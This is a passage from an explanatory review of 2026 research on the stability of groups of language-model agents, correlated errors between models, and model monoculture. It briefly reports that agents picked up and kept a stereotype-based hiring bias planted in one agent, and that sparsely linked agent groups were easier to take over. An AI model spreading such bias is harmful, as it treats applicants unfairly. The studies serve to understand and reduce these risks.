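Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, kept the number of agents fixed and changed the rules. In their bank run, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to stay or withdraw. Once the bank runs out of cash, it must sell assets at a discount, so each withdrawal leaves less for the others. In debt rollover, eight lenders decide whether to renew loans to a borrower whose assets pay out later. In crowdfunding, 15 backers can pledge one unit each, and the project needs 14 pledges.

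Fu and colleagues tested seven models: two GPT models and one each from the Claude, DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax families. All the agents in a run used the same model. At first the agents could not communicate or make agreements. The researchers then tried three kinds of commitment, which the simulation enforced. In the first, the bank, borrower or founder could pay agents to promise to keep their money in. In the second, it could ask for the same promise without paying. In the third, the agents could form a coalition of their own. The table shows the number of failures in 35 runs, five for each model.

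| Rules | Bank run | Debt rollover | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreements | 27 | 29 | 8 |
| Paid promises | 16 | 17 | 1 |
| Unpaid promises | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Coalitions | 9 | 15 | 5 |

In ecological terms, the commitments lowered interaction strength (σ). Without them, one withdrawal makes others more likely, but an agent whose money is locked in cannot react by withdrawing. The commitments also added links, since agents could learn what others had promised. All three arrangements combined locked funds with new information, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

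Paid promises helped banks and borrowers less because the promised payments counted as debts, which brought the bank or borrower closer to failure. In crowdfunding, paid promises produced the fewest failures, but only because of one model, Claude. Its agents accounted for all five failures under unpaid promises and all five under coalitions, but they launched the project every time the founder paid.

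A model that is stable in one setting may be unstable in another. Without agreements, the DeepSeek agents kept their bank from failing in all five runs but let the borrower default in all five.

Timing also seemed to matter. Of the 29 rollover failures without agreements, 26 came before the borrower's first assets paid out. Across the experiments, runs in which agents committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. This is only a correlation, and agents that commit early may already be less inclined to withdraw.

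The failure rates are not forecasts for real banks, since the researchers chose the finances so that a group could either succeed or fail. Random draws may also have raised the rates. Each agent reported a probability of withdrawing, and the software used it to draw the agent's action at random. A depositor that reports 5% in every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at least once in 12 rounds, so about seven of 15 such depositors would withdraw at some point, although all of them strongly favoured staying. Agents that chose an action outright might cause fewer runs.

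### Traffic jams from inconsistent decisions

In 2008, researchers asked 22 people to drive at a steady speed around a 230-metre ring road. Stop-and-go waves appeared even though nothing blocked the road. Qi and Guan (2026) simulated the same road in *Sustained Heterogeneity*. The language model GLM-4-Flash adjusted the cars' speeds twice a second, while separate safety software prevented collisions.

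When a standard car-following formula controlled all 22 cars, they travelled at a steady 7.8 metres per second. When the language model controlled them, their average speed fell to 5.4 metres per second and the standard deviation rose to 2.1. When the cars' decisions first differed, their target speeds were spread by only about 0.06 metres per second, so the differences grew about 35-fold.

The waves arose because the model responded inconsistently to similar situations, not because of lasting differences between drivers. Ten seconds into one run, two neighbouring cars both had gaps of about 5 metres ahead, but the model slowed one slightly and sped up the other. All the AI drivers used the same model and instructions, and when Qi and Guan gave formula-driven cars different following distances, traffic still flowed steadily.

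Random noise was not enough to explain the waves either. Strong noise in the acceleration of formula-driven cars produced a standard deviation of at most 0.37 in the main comparison. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 0.6 to 0.1 reduced the standard deviation only from 2.1 to 2.0. Unlike the noisy formula-driven cars, the AI drivers made decisions that also responded to the traffic their earlier decisions had created.

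Crowding lowered the number of AI drivers needed to start the waves:

| Cars on the 230-metre road | Gap when evenly spaced | AI-driven cars at the transition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.5 m | No transition, even with all 10 |
| 14 | 11.9 m | 11 |
| 18 | 8.3 m | 9 |
| 22 | 6.0 m | 5 |

Adding cars to the same road raises S, but it also shortens the gaps, so each car must react more strongly to the one ahead, which raises σ. Qi and Guan separated the two effects by doubling both the cars and the road, and found that 44 cars on 460 metres were more stable than 22 cars on 230 metres. This agrees with May's criterion, since neither the number of links per car nor their strength had changed. But the comparison used only three runs per condition, and a ring where each driver follows one car is very different from a random network.

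Replacing formula-driven cars with AI-driven ones also removes damping, the closest equivalent here of self-limitation (d). In free-flowing traffic, a formula-driven car passes on about 18% of a slow disturbance from the car ahead, so less than 1% remains after three such cars. For waves to persist with only five AI drivers among 22 cars, those drivers would have to amplify disturbances strongly, or the other cars would have to damp them less in heavy traffic than in free flow. Qi and Guan did not measure either effect.

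They propose that small changes in speed shorten some gaps until the safety software brakes hard, which sends a wave backwards. But when they reduced the safety software to a minimum, the standard deviation of speed rose from 2.1 to 3.0, so on balance the software seems to have restrained the waves. They have not yet run the most direct test of their explanation, which is to make all the AI drivers aim for the same speed. The results come from one model with one set of instructions in Chinese, and the drivers could not communicate.

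### When agents keep adding errors

May's criterion shows whether an existing disturbance fades, but language-model agents keep creating new ones. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compared agents arranged in a chain, a star and a mesh, using the size of the largest eigenvalue to predict which would be most stable. The predicted ranking was the reverse of the actual one. The chain's eigenvalue was the smallest, at 1, so it should have been the most stable, but it built up about twice as much error as the other two.

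Suppose nine agents work in a chain, and each passes on the errors it receives and adds an independent one of typical size 1. No agent amplifies errors, but the final error has a typical size of √9, or 3, and longer chains produce larger errors. If each agent removed half of the error it received, the final error would typically stay below about 1.2 however long the chain was. Self-limitation therefore matters even when nothing in the network amplifies errors. Ecologists similarly distinguish a system's return speed after a disturbance from its variability.

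### What official guidance recommends

AI developers, government institutes and academics met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety. Guidance on AI agents followed in July, setting out ten principles, including multi-agent stability. This principle covers failures that arise from interactions between agents, such as feedback loops and cascades, which tests of single agents can miss. Under this principle, developers should set rules for how agents delegate work and share information, and work out how errors could spread. Organizations that deploy agents should test them as a group, even if each agent has passed its own tests.

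The guidance also describes measures that companies and standards groups have proposed. Most have a rough ecological counterpart:

| Measure | Ecological counterpart |
|---|---|
| Limit how many agents run at once | Fewer components (lower S) |
| Isolate agents from one another, and limit chains of delegation | Fewer links (lower C) |
| Check sensitive actions against fixed rules, and control what information agents pass on | Weaker links (lower σ) |
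| Cap the damage that one fault can do | Self-limitation (d), but only at the cap |
| Slow down, pause or stop an agent, depending on how badly it behaves | Stronger self-limitation (higher d), after a delay |

The last measure comes from a separate principle on interruptibility.

The experiments support these measures only in part. Isolation stops faults from spreading, but Passaro and colleagues found that most groups with fewer links were easier to take over. In the financial experiments, agents failed less often when they could make commitments and learn about other agents' commitments. As with banks, whether removing a link helps depends on what passes through it. The principle also gives no figures for how many agents or links are too many.

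### The missing community matrix

Calculating such figures from May's theory requires a community matrix, and nobody appears to have published one estimated for deployed AI agents. Several papers from 2026 instead define similar matrices in theory. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) builds its matrix from the probabilities that one agent adopts another's claims, and false claims multiply if the largest eigenvalue is above 1. *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (2026) derives a limit on how tightly models can be linked, but assumes the system is linear.

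*Contagion Networks* (2026) describes how preferences spread among agents that evaluate work. It sets every diagonal entry of its matrix to 1, so an agent on its own never corrects itself. If two such agents reinforce each other with a strength of only 0.05, the largest eigenvalue is 1.05 and their shared preference grows. The amplification comes partly from the choice of diagonal entries, which would normally include self-limitation.

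*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) acknowledges that applying its equations to a real group of language models would first require identifying the group's equilibrium and Jacobian, the kind of matrix May studied.

The traffic experiment comes closest to providing one. Qi and Guan calculated how a formula-driven car responds to small changes in its own speed, its gap and the speed of the car ahead, but not how the AI drivers respond. They could measure this by giving the model the same traffic situation many times, repeating the process with one of these quantities slightly changed, and comparing the average replies. If replies vary by 0.08 metres per second and the change shifts the average by 0.02, about 500 replies to each version would measure the shift to within about 0.005. Testing all three quantities would take about 3,000 replies, less than a quarter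 of the 13,200 in one full run.

Deployed agents would be much harder to measure. A group of 1,200 has about 1.4 million possible effects of one agent on another, and researchers would have to disturb each agent repeatedly while recording all the others. If the agents belonged to different companies, every company would have to agree to the test.

Some groups of agents also have no equilibrium around which to measure stability. A simulated bank run ends when the bank fails or the last round passes, and the bank's finances can change throughout. Researchers can still count failures, as Fu and colleagues did, and repeat the count with more agents. That would give them a failure rate for each group size tested, but no formula for larger groups.

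## How different are AI systems from one another, and does difference protect?

Most of the groups in those experiments ran on a single model. Researchers call the same situation on a larger scale a monoculture, where many people or companies rely on one model or on models that behave alike. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants.

The danger of a monoculture is correlated error. Two models have correlated errors if one is more likely to be wrong when the other is wrong. Suppose two models each miss 5% of tumours, and a doctor looks again if either model flags a scan. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.25% of tumours. If the second model is a copy of the first, together they still miss 5%, so the second model adds nothing.

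Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out the argument against algorithmic monoculture in 2021. One of their claims is that a shared algorithm can harm the firms that use it. In a small example, two firms take turns hiring from three applicants, one of whom is clearly the best. Each firm ranks the best applicant first half the time, and is otherwise equally likely to rank them second or last. If the firms judge independently, one of them hires the best applicant 81% of the time. If both instead adopt the same screening tool, which ranks the best applicant first 55% of the time, that applicant is hired only 78% of the time. The tool is more accurate than either firm, but the second firm no longer has a separate chance to correct the first firm's mistake.

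### How often models make the same mistakes

Whether today's models form a monoculture depends on how often they fail together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford University's Helm. When two models both got a question wrong, the researchers checked whether they had chosen the same wrong answer.

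| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Buying models from different companies does not prevent shared errors. When two models on Helm were both wrong, those from the same company chose the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. Accuracy had a much larger effect, raising agreement by about 14 points, to roughly 74%, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

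Shared mistakes are also hard for AI systems to detect. Developers often use one model to grade another, and the grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. In Kim and colleagues' tests, graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the grader's own company.

The team then simulated a job market using real résumés. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. The 20 firms left about as many people without an interview as five or six firms choosing at random would have.

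This comparison overstates the harm, because all the firms were filling the same job and some applicants were presumably unsuited to it. Careful human recruiters would also reject many of the same people. Two of the researchers, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, had argued in earlier work that a monoculture can benefit applicants on average. About the same number of people get jobs, and those who receive offers have more choice about where they work.

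### Three forecasters that count as little more than one

The effective-number formula from the grassland section, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), needs a correlation between errors, which an agreement rate does not provide. Spiro (2026) measured such correlations for forecasts in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* by asking three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probability of each of 568 events. The events came from questions on the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known.

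The correlation between two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82 for every pair. The average was 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. At a correlation of 0.78, three models count as about 1.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation can never raise that number above 1/0.78, or about 1.3.

Averaging the models' forecasts would therefore help only slightly. Spiro's figures imply that the average of all three would have a mean squared error of about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of them. Part of the remaining error is a bias that averaging cannot remove, because all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

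However, a high correlation between the models' errors does not prove that they reason alike. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If two people who have never met each calculate that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, they will have the same error after every toss. Their errors will have a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake. Some of the correlation between the models must likewise come from events that nobody could have predicted.

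Unpredictable events cannot explain all of the models' error, because the combined forecast of Metaculus users had a mean squared error of 0.084, about half that of the models. Some of the gap may come from users having more recent news. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3, but he took this range from earlier work and did not measure it on the same questions.

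He also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. Forecasts by Metaculus users did not detectably shift towards the models' forecasts after ChatGPT's release, once he allowed for both becoming more accurate. But his test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters, who may be less likely than most people to copy an AI model.

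### What would independent models look like?

Researchers can call models too similar only if they know how similar independent models would be. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that researchers choose this baseline and that their choice can determine the result. The paper is partly self-criticism, since Raghavan helped start the monoculture argument and Garg worked on the leaderboard study.

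Kim and colleagues' baseline of 33% on Helm assumes that all three wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen. Suppose instead that 70% of mistakes are one wrong answer, 20% are another and 10% are the third. Two models that make mistakes independently would then choose the same answer 54% of the time when both are wrong, which is close to the observed 60%.

Differences in difficulty have a similar effect. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, so that each model gets them right 90% of the time, and half are hard, so that each gets them right 50% of the time. The models answer independently, and each scores 70% overall. Two models will be wrong together on 13% of questions, because their mistakes cluster on the hard half. A researcher who knew only the overall score would expect 9%.

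Jo and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each question on the same two leaderboards and adjusted the baseline for it. To account for tempting wrong answers, they treated every answer option as a separate item with its own difficulty. The excess correlation between models shrank substantially, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

But this correction can also hide a real monoculture. The only evidence that a question is hard is that many models get it wrong, so if all the models in a study share a flaw, the questions that expose it will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared unrelated. Their similarity reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies, because some of those models could answer questions that OpenAI's could not. The same thing happened with a group of simple statistical models that shared one design.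 The researchers also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

Some evidence of monoculture holds up despite the objection. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models fell into two clusters that reflected their developer and model family. Neither overall accuracy nor skill in particular subjects explained the clusters. On Helm, models differed mainly in overall ability, which could mean either that they err independently or that they are too alike for the data to show what they share.

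When several models fail together, the immediate harm is the same whatever the cause. If three models miss the same tumour, the patient suffers whether the models share a flaw or the scan was hard to read. But the cause affects what the hospital should do next. A model with different training might catch a tumour that the others miss because of a shared flaw. If the scan was unclear, a fourth model would probably miss the tumour too, and the hospital would do better to buy a sharper scanner.

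### Do mixed groups do better?

The most direct way to test whether difference protects is to compare groups of different models with groups of identical ones. In a simple majority vote, three identical models do no better or worse than one. Three independent models do better than one if each is usually right, and worse if each is usually wrong. For example, on a yes-or-no question, if each independent model is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right 78% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 35% of the time.

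Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found large gains from mixing different agents. They tested three small models, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, on seven sets of questions about mathematics, logic, medicine and common sense. In some groups, each agent also had a different persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. The table shows the results when agents answered separately and then voted.

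| What differed between agents | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any group size |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 65.5% |
| Persona | 8 | 66.0% |
| Model | 4 | 71.5% |
| Model and persona | 2 | 76.9% |

When the agents debated for four rounds instead of voting, the results were almost the same.

The comparison favors the mixed groups because it averages the figures for identical agents over the three models. If the models scored 55%, 65% and 75% on their own, a mixed group that scored 70% would beat the 65% average but not the best model. The results still show that a user who doesn't know which model is best can gain by mixing them.

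Yang and colleagues also measured how much the agents' answers differed in meaning. From this they calculated an effective number of separate lines of reasoning, using the same entropy formula as MacArthur's index of energy paths. On a set of science questions, giving identical models different personas raised this number from 1.20 to 1.35 but improved the accuracy of voting by only 0.2 percentage points, so agents can sound different and still make the same mistakes. Mixing different models raised the number less, to 1.25, but improved accuracy by 2.5 points.

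### Shared blind spots and narrowing conversations

Two other studies found little or no benefit from mixing models. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents with different roles write and review code, assess job applicants and review scientific papers. Over five rounds, the agents saw the group's assessments and revised their own. In most settings, the variance between their scores fell by half or more.

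Agents that share good evidence should come to agree, so the harm came from what these agents agreed on, not from agreement itself. Reviewing code as a group reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half, but some kinds of flaw became more common in code that the reviewers considered ready to use. Groups built on different models tended to miss the same kinds, so an attacker who learned to exploit one of these flaws could use the same attack against many unrelated programs.

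The hiring experiment gives clearer evidence of harm, because the researchers introduced the error themselves. For two rounds, they instructed one agent to favour applicants according to ethnic or gender stereotypes, and then they removed the instruction. The other agents picked up the bias and kept it. In the paper reviews, the score gap between favoured and unfavoured research fields widened from round to round.

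Ganesh and colleagues then repeated the experiments with groups of different models, and all three problems persisted. In the coding task, one model wrote the code and another reviewed it, and the team tried all six such pairings of three models.

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three agents talk to one another for 200 to 1,000 rounds with no set topic and no new information from outside. The agents kept using new words, but the range of meanings narrowed and the conversation never moved far from where it had started. People discussing matched topics on Reddit covered a wider range.

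Kong and colleagues tried 13 ways of restoring variety, including combining models from different families. None worked reliably. Making word choice much more random increased one model's vocabulary 36-fold, but its conversation covered less ground than before. The narrowing also appeared when a single model talked to itself, so it does not depend on interaction between agents. But the team ran most conditions only three times for each model, so they could have missed a moderate benefit from mixing models.

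The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they gave the agents different tasks and measured different things.

| Study | Task | Measure | Effect of mixing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Questions with a known answer | Share answered correctly | Large gain over the average single model |
| Ganesh and colleagues | Judging code, applicants and papers | Particular shared failures | No noticeable reduction |
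| Kong and colleagues | Conversation without a topic | Range of meanings | No reliable increase |

When a question has one right answer, agents that reason correctly will all reach it, while the others may scatter among several wrong answers. A vote can then pick out the right answer even if fewer than half of the agents chose it. Voting does not catch a security flaw that no reviewer notices. A conversation without a topic has no right answer, so differences between the models cannot cancel out errors.

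A group can also be more accurate on average and still have dangerous blind spots. Ganesh and colleagues found in one experiment that the total number of flaws fell while some kinds spread. An average score across seven sets of questions would not show this, just as a steady hay harvest does not show the loss of a single grass species.

### Who talks to whom

How agents interact can matter as much as which models they use. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents write more than 10,000 research proposals, mostly with a single model, and estimated the effective number of distinct ideas. The estimate was 8.1 for groups in which all the agents played junior researchers, compared with 4.7 for groups in which they played experts from different fields. The experts' proposals scored slightly higher for quality, at 8.5 out of 10 compared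 with 7.9.

Increasing the number of agents from three to seven raised the total number of distinct ideas only from about 3.1 to 3.3, because the number per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Groups kept more variety if the agents wrote down their ideas before seeing anyone else's, or worked in separate subgroups for part of the time. Group structure had the same general effects when the groups mixed models from three companies.

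These findings suggest that collecting agents' judgements before they talk is an easy way to protect whatever diversity a group already has. If the hiring agents in Ganesh and colleagues' experiment had submitted final scores before reading one another's comments, the biased agent could have distorted only its own score. But the group would have lost the benefits of discussion, such as the lower overall rate of flaws in the code.

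### Models trained on one another's output

Earlier models also influence later ones, because developers train new models on text from the internet, and models write a growing share of that text. A model trained repeatedly on its own output gradually gets worse, which researchers call model collapse. Rare facts and phrases disappear from its output, and its errors become training data for the next round.

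Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a variety of models slows this decline. They randomly divided a fixed collection of about 800,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia among 1, 2, 4 or 16 identical copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its share. Every model then wrote new text by continuing passages from its share. The researchers pooled and shuffled this output, divided it equally among the models and trained them on it. They did this for ten rounds, and ran the experiment with each of two model families, OPT and GPT-2.

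After each round they measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts real text it has not seen, so lower is better. A perplexity of 30 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 30 equally likely tokens.

| Number of models | Tokens per model in each round | Performance over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800,000 | Best at first, then a steep decline |
| 2 | 400,000 | Good at first, then a strong decline |
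| 4 | 200,000 | Best average over all ten rounds |
| 16 | 50,000 | Worst at first, then gradual improvement |

The single model had the best average only over the first three rounds with OPT and the first two with GPT-2. Over all ten rounds, four models did best in both families. The longer the process ran, the more models it took to get the best average, including when the researchers extended the OPT experiment to 20 rounds.

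Hodel and West averaged perplexity over all the rounds so far, so a single model can keep the best average for a while after other groups have started doing better. Suppose the single model's perplexity starts at 30 and rises by 4 a round, while a more varied group's stays at 38. The single model is worse from the fourth round onwards, but the two averages are still equal after five rounds.

Hodel and West attribute the result to how much each model can learn from the pooled text. A model's own output repeats its mistakes and gives it little new information, while output from a model trained on other articles can add something new. A single model has only its own output to learn from, and it trains on more of that output than each member of a group does, which speeds up the decline.

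Diversity helped more when the models were larger. With OPT models almost three times as large, the single model declined faster, and 16 models had the best average over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text in every round slowed the decline, mostly for the single model, which narrowed the gap between the groups. The best number of models still rose over time in much the same way, as it did when the models chose words more randomly.

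### How far the retraining result reaches

The experiment's larger models had about 350 million weights, and the most capable current models are probably thousands of times larger. Their developers also filter training text and add much more human writing than the 10% tested in the experiment. Either practice could slow the collapse enough to postpone the benefit of diversity for many generations.

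The experiment also changed two things at once. Dividing the text among 16 models makes them differ, but it also gives each one only a sixteenth as much to train on. When the generated text is poor, training on less of it does less damage. Hodel and West concluded from further tests that the amount of training text could not fully explain the result, but they acknowledge that it contributes.

The experiment's measure of diversity also reflects little of how much the models differed. It is the exponential of MacArthur's entropy formula, applied to each model's share of the group, and with equal shares it equals the number of models. Sixteen near-copies would score 16, just like sixteen unrelated models. If the measure instead counted independent models, a set whose errors were as strongly correlated as those of Spiro's forecasters could never score more than 1.3. A group of models from companies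 that train on much the same internet text may therefore get less protection than the groups in the experiment, which began with separate pieces of text.

The experiment shows only that the models became worse at predicting Wikipedia text, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity does not measure whether a model's statements are true. Although the title refers to "knowledge collapse", the experiment does not show that people who used the models would come to know less.

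Hodel and West suggest that governments could monitor how similar models are becoming and subsidize specialized ones trained on less common data. Specialized models need not be worse at the start. When the researchers tested each community's model on text from that community instead of on a general test, the single model's early advantage could disappear.

### What diversity costs

Outside such specialized uses, diversity often means using a weaker model alongside the best one, and the correlation between their errors determines whether this is worthwhile. Suppose a user averages the estimates of two models, neither of which is biased. If their errors are independent, the average beats the better model as long as the weaker model's typical error is less than 73% larger. At a correlation of 0.78, the weaker model's error can be at most about 12% larger. Beyond that, the user would do better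 to ignore the second model. (Giving the better model more weight relaxes the limit, but also reduces how much the second model can contribute.)

Each additional model also needs testing and may have faults of its own. If a company runs five services on one model with a 4% chance of a serious hidden flaw, there is a 4% chance that all five have the flaw. If it runs them on five different models, each with an independent 4% chance of a flaw, the chance that all five are affected falls to about one in ten million, but the chance that at least one is affected rises to 18%.

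The safer arrangement depends on how the five services work together. If any one can take over from the others, five different models are safer, because the company loses service only when all of them fail. If a task has to pass through all five in turn, a single well-tested model is safer, because one flaw is enough to spoil the task. Regulators face a similar choice with banks, where identical holdings make individual failures rarer but joint failures more likely.

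Using different models also creates more kinds of interaction to check. Ten models can form 45 pairs, and an update to one model changes nine of them. Using a single model avoids this work but does not guarantee consistent behaviour. The AI-driven cars on the ring road all used the same model and still caused traffic jams.

An operator can estimate the benefit of a second model before adopting it. It can run both models on the same past cases, including the kinds where a failure would do the most damage, and count how often the second model is right when the first is wrong. If that rarely happens, the second model offers little protection, even if it comes from a different company.
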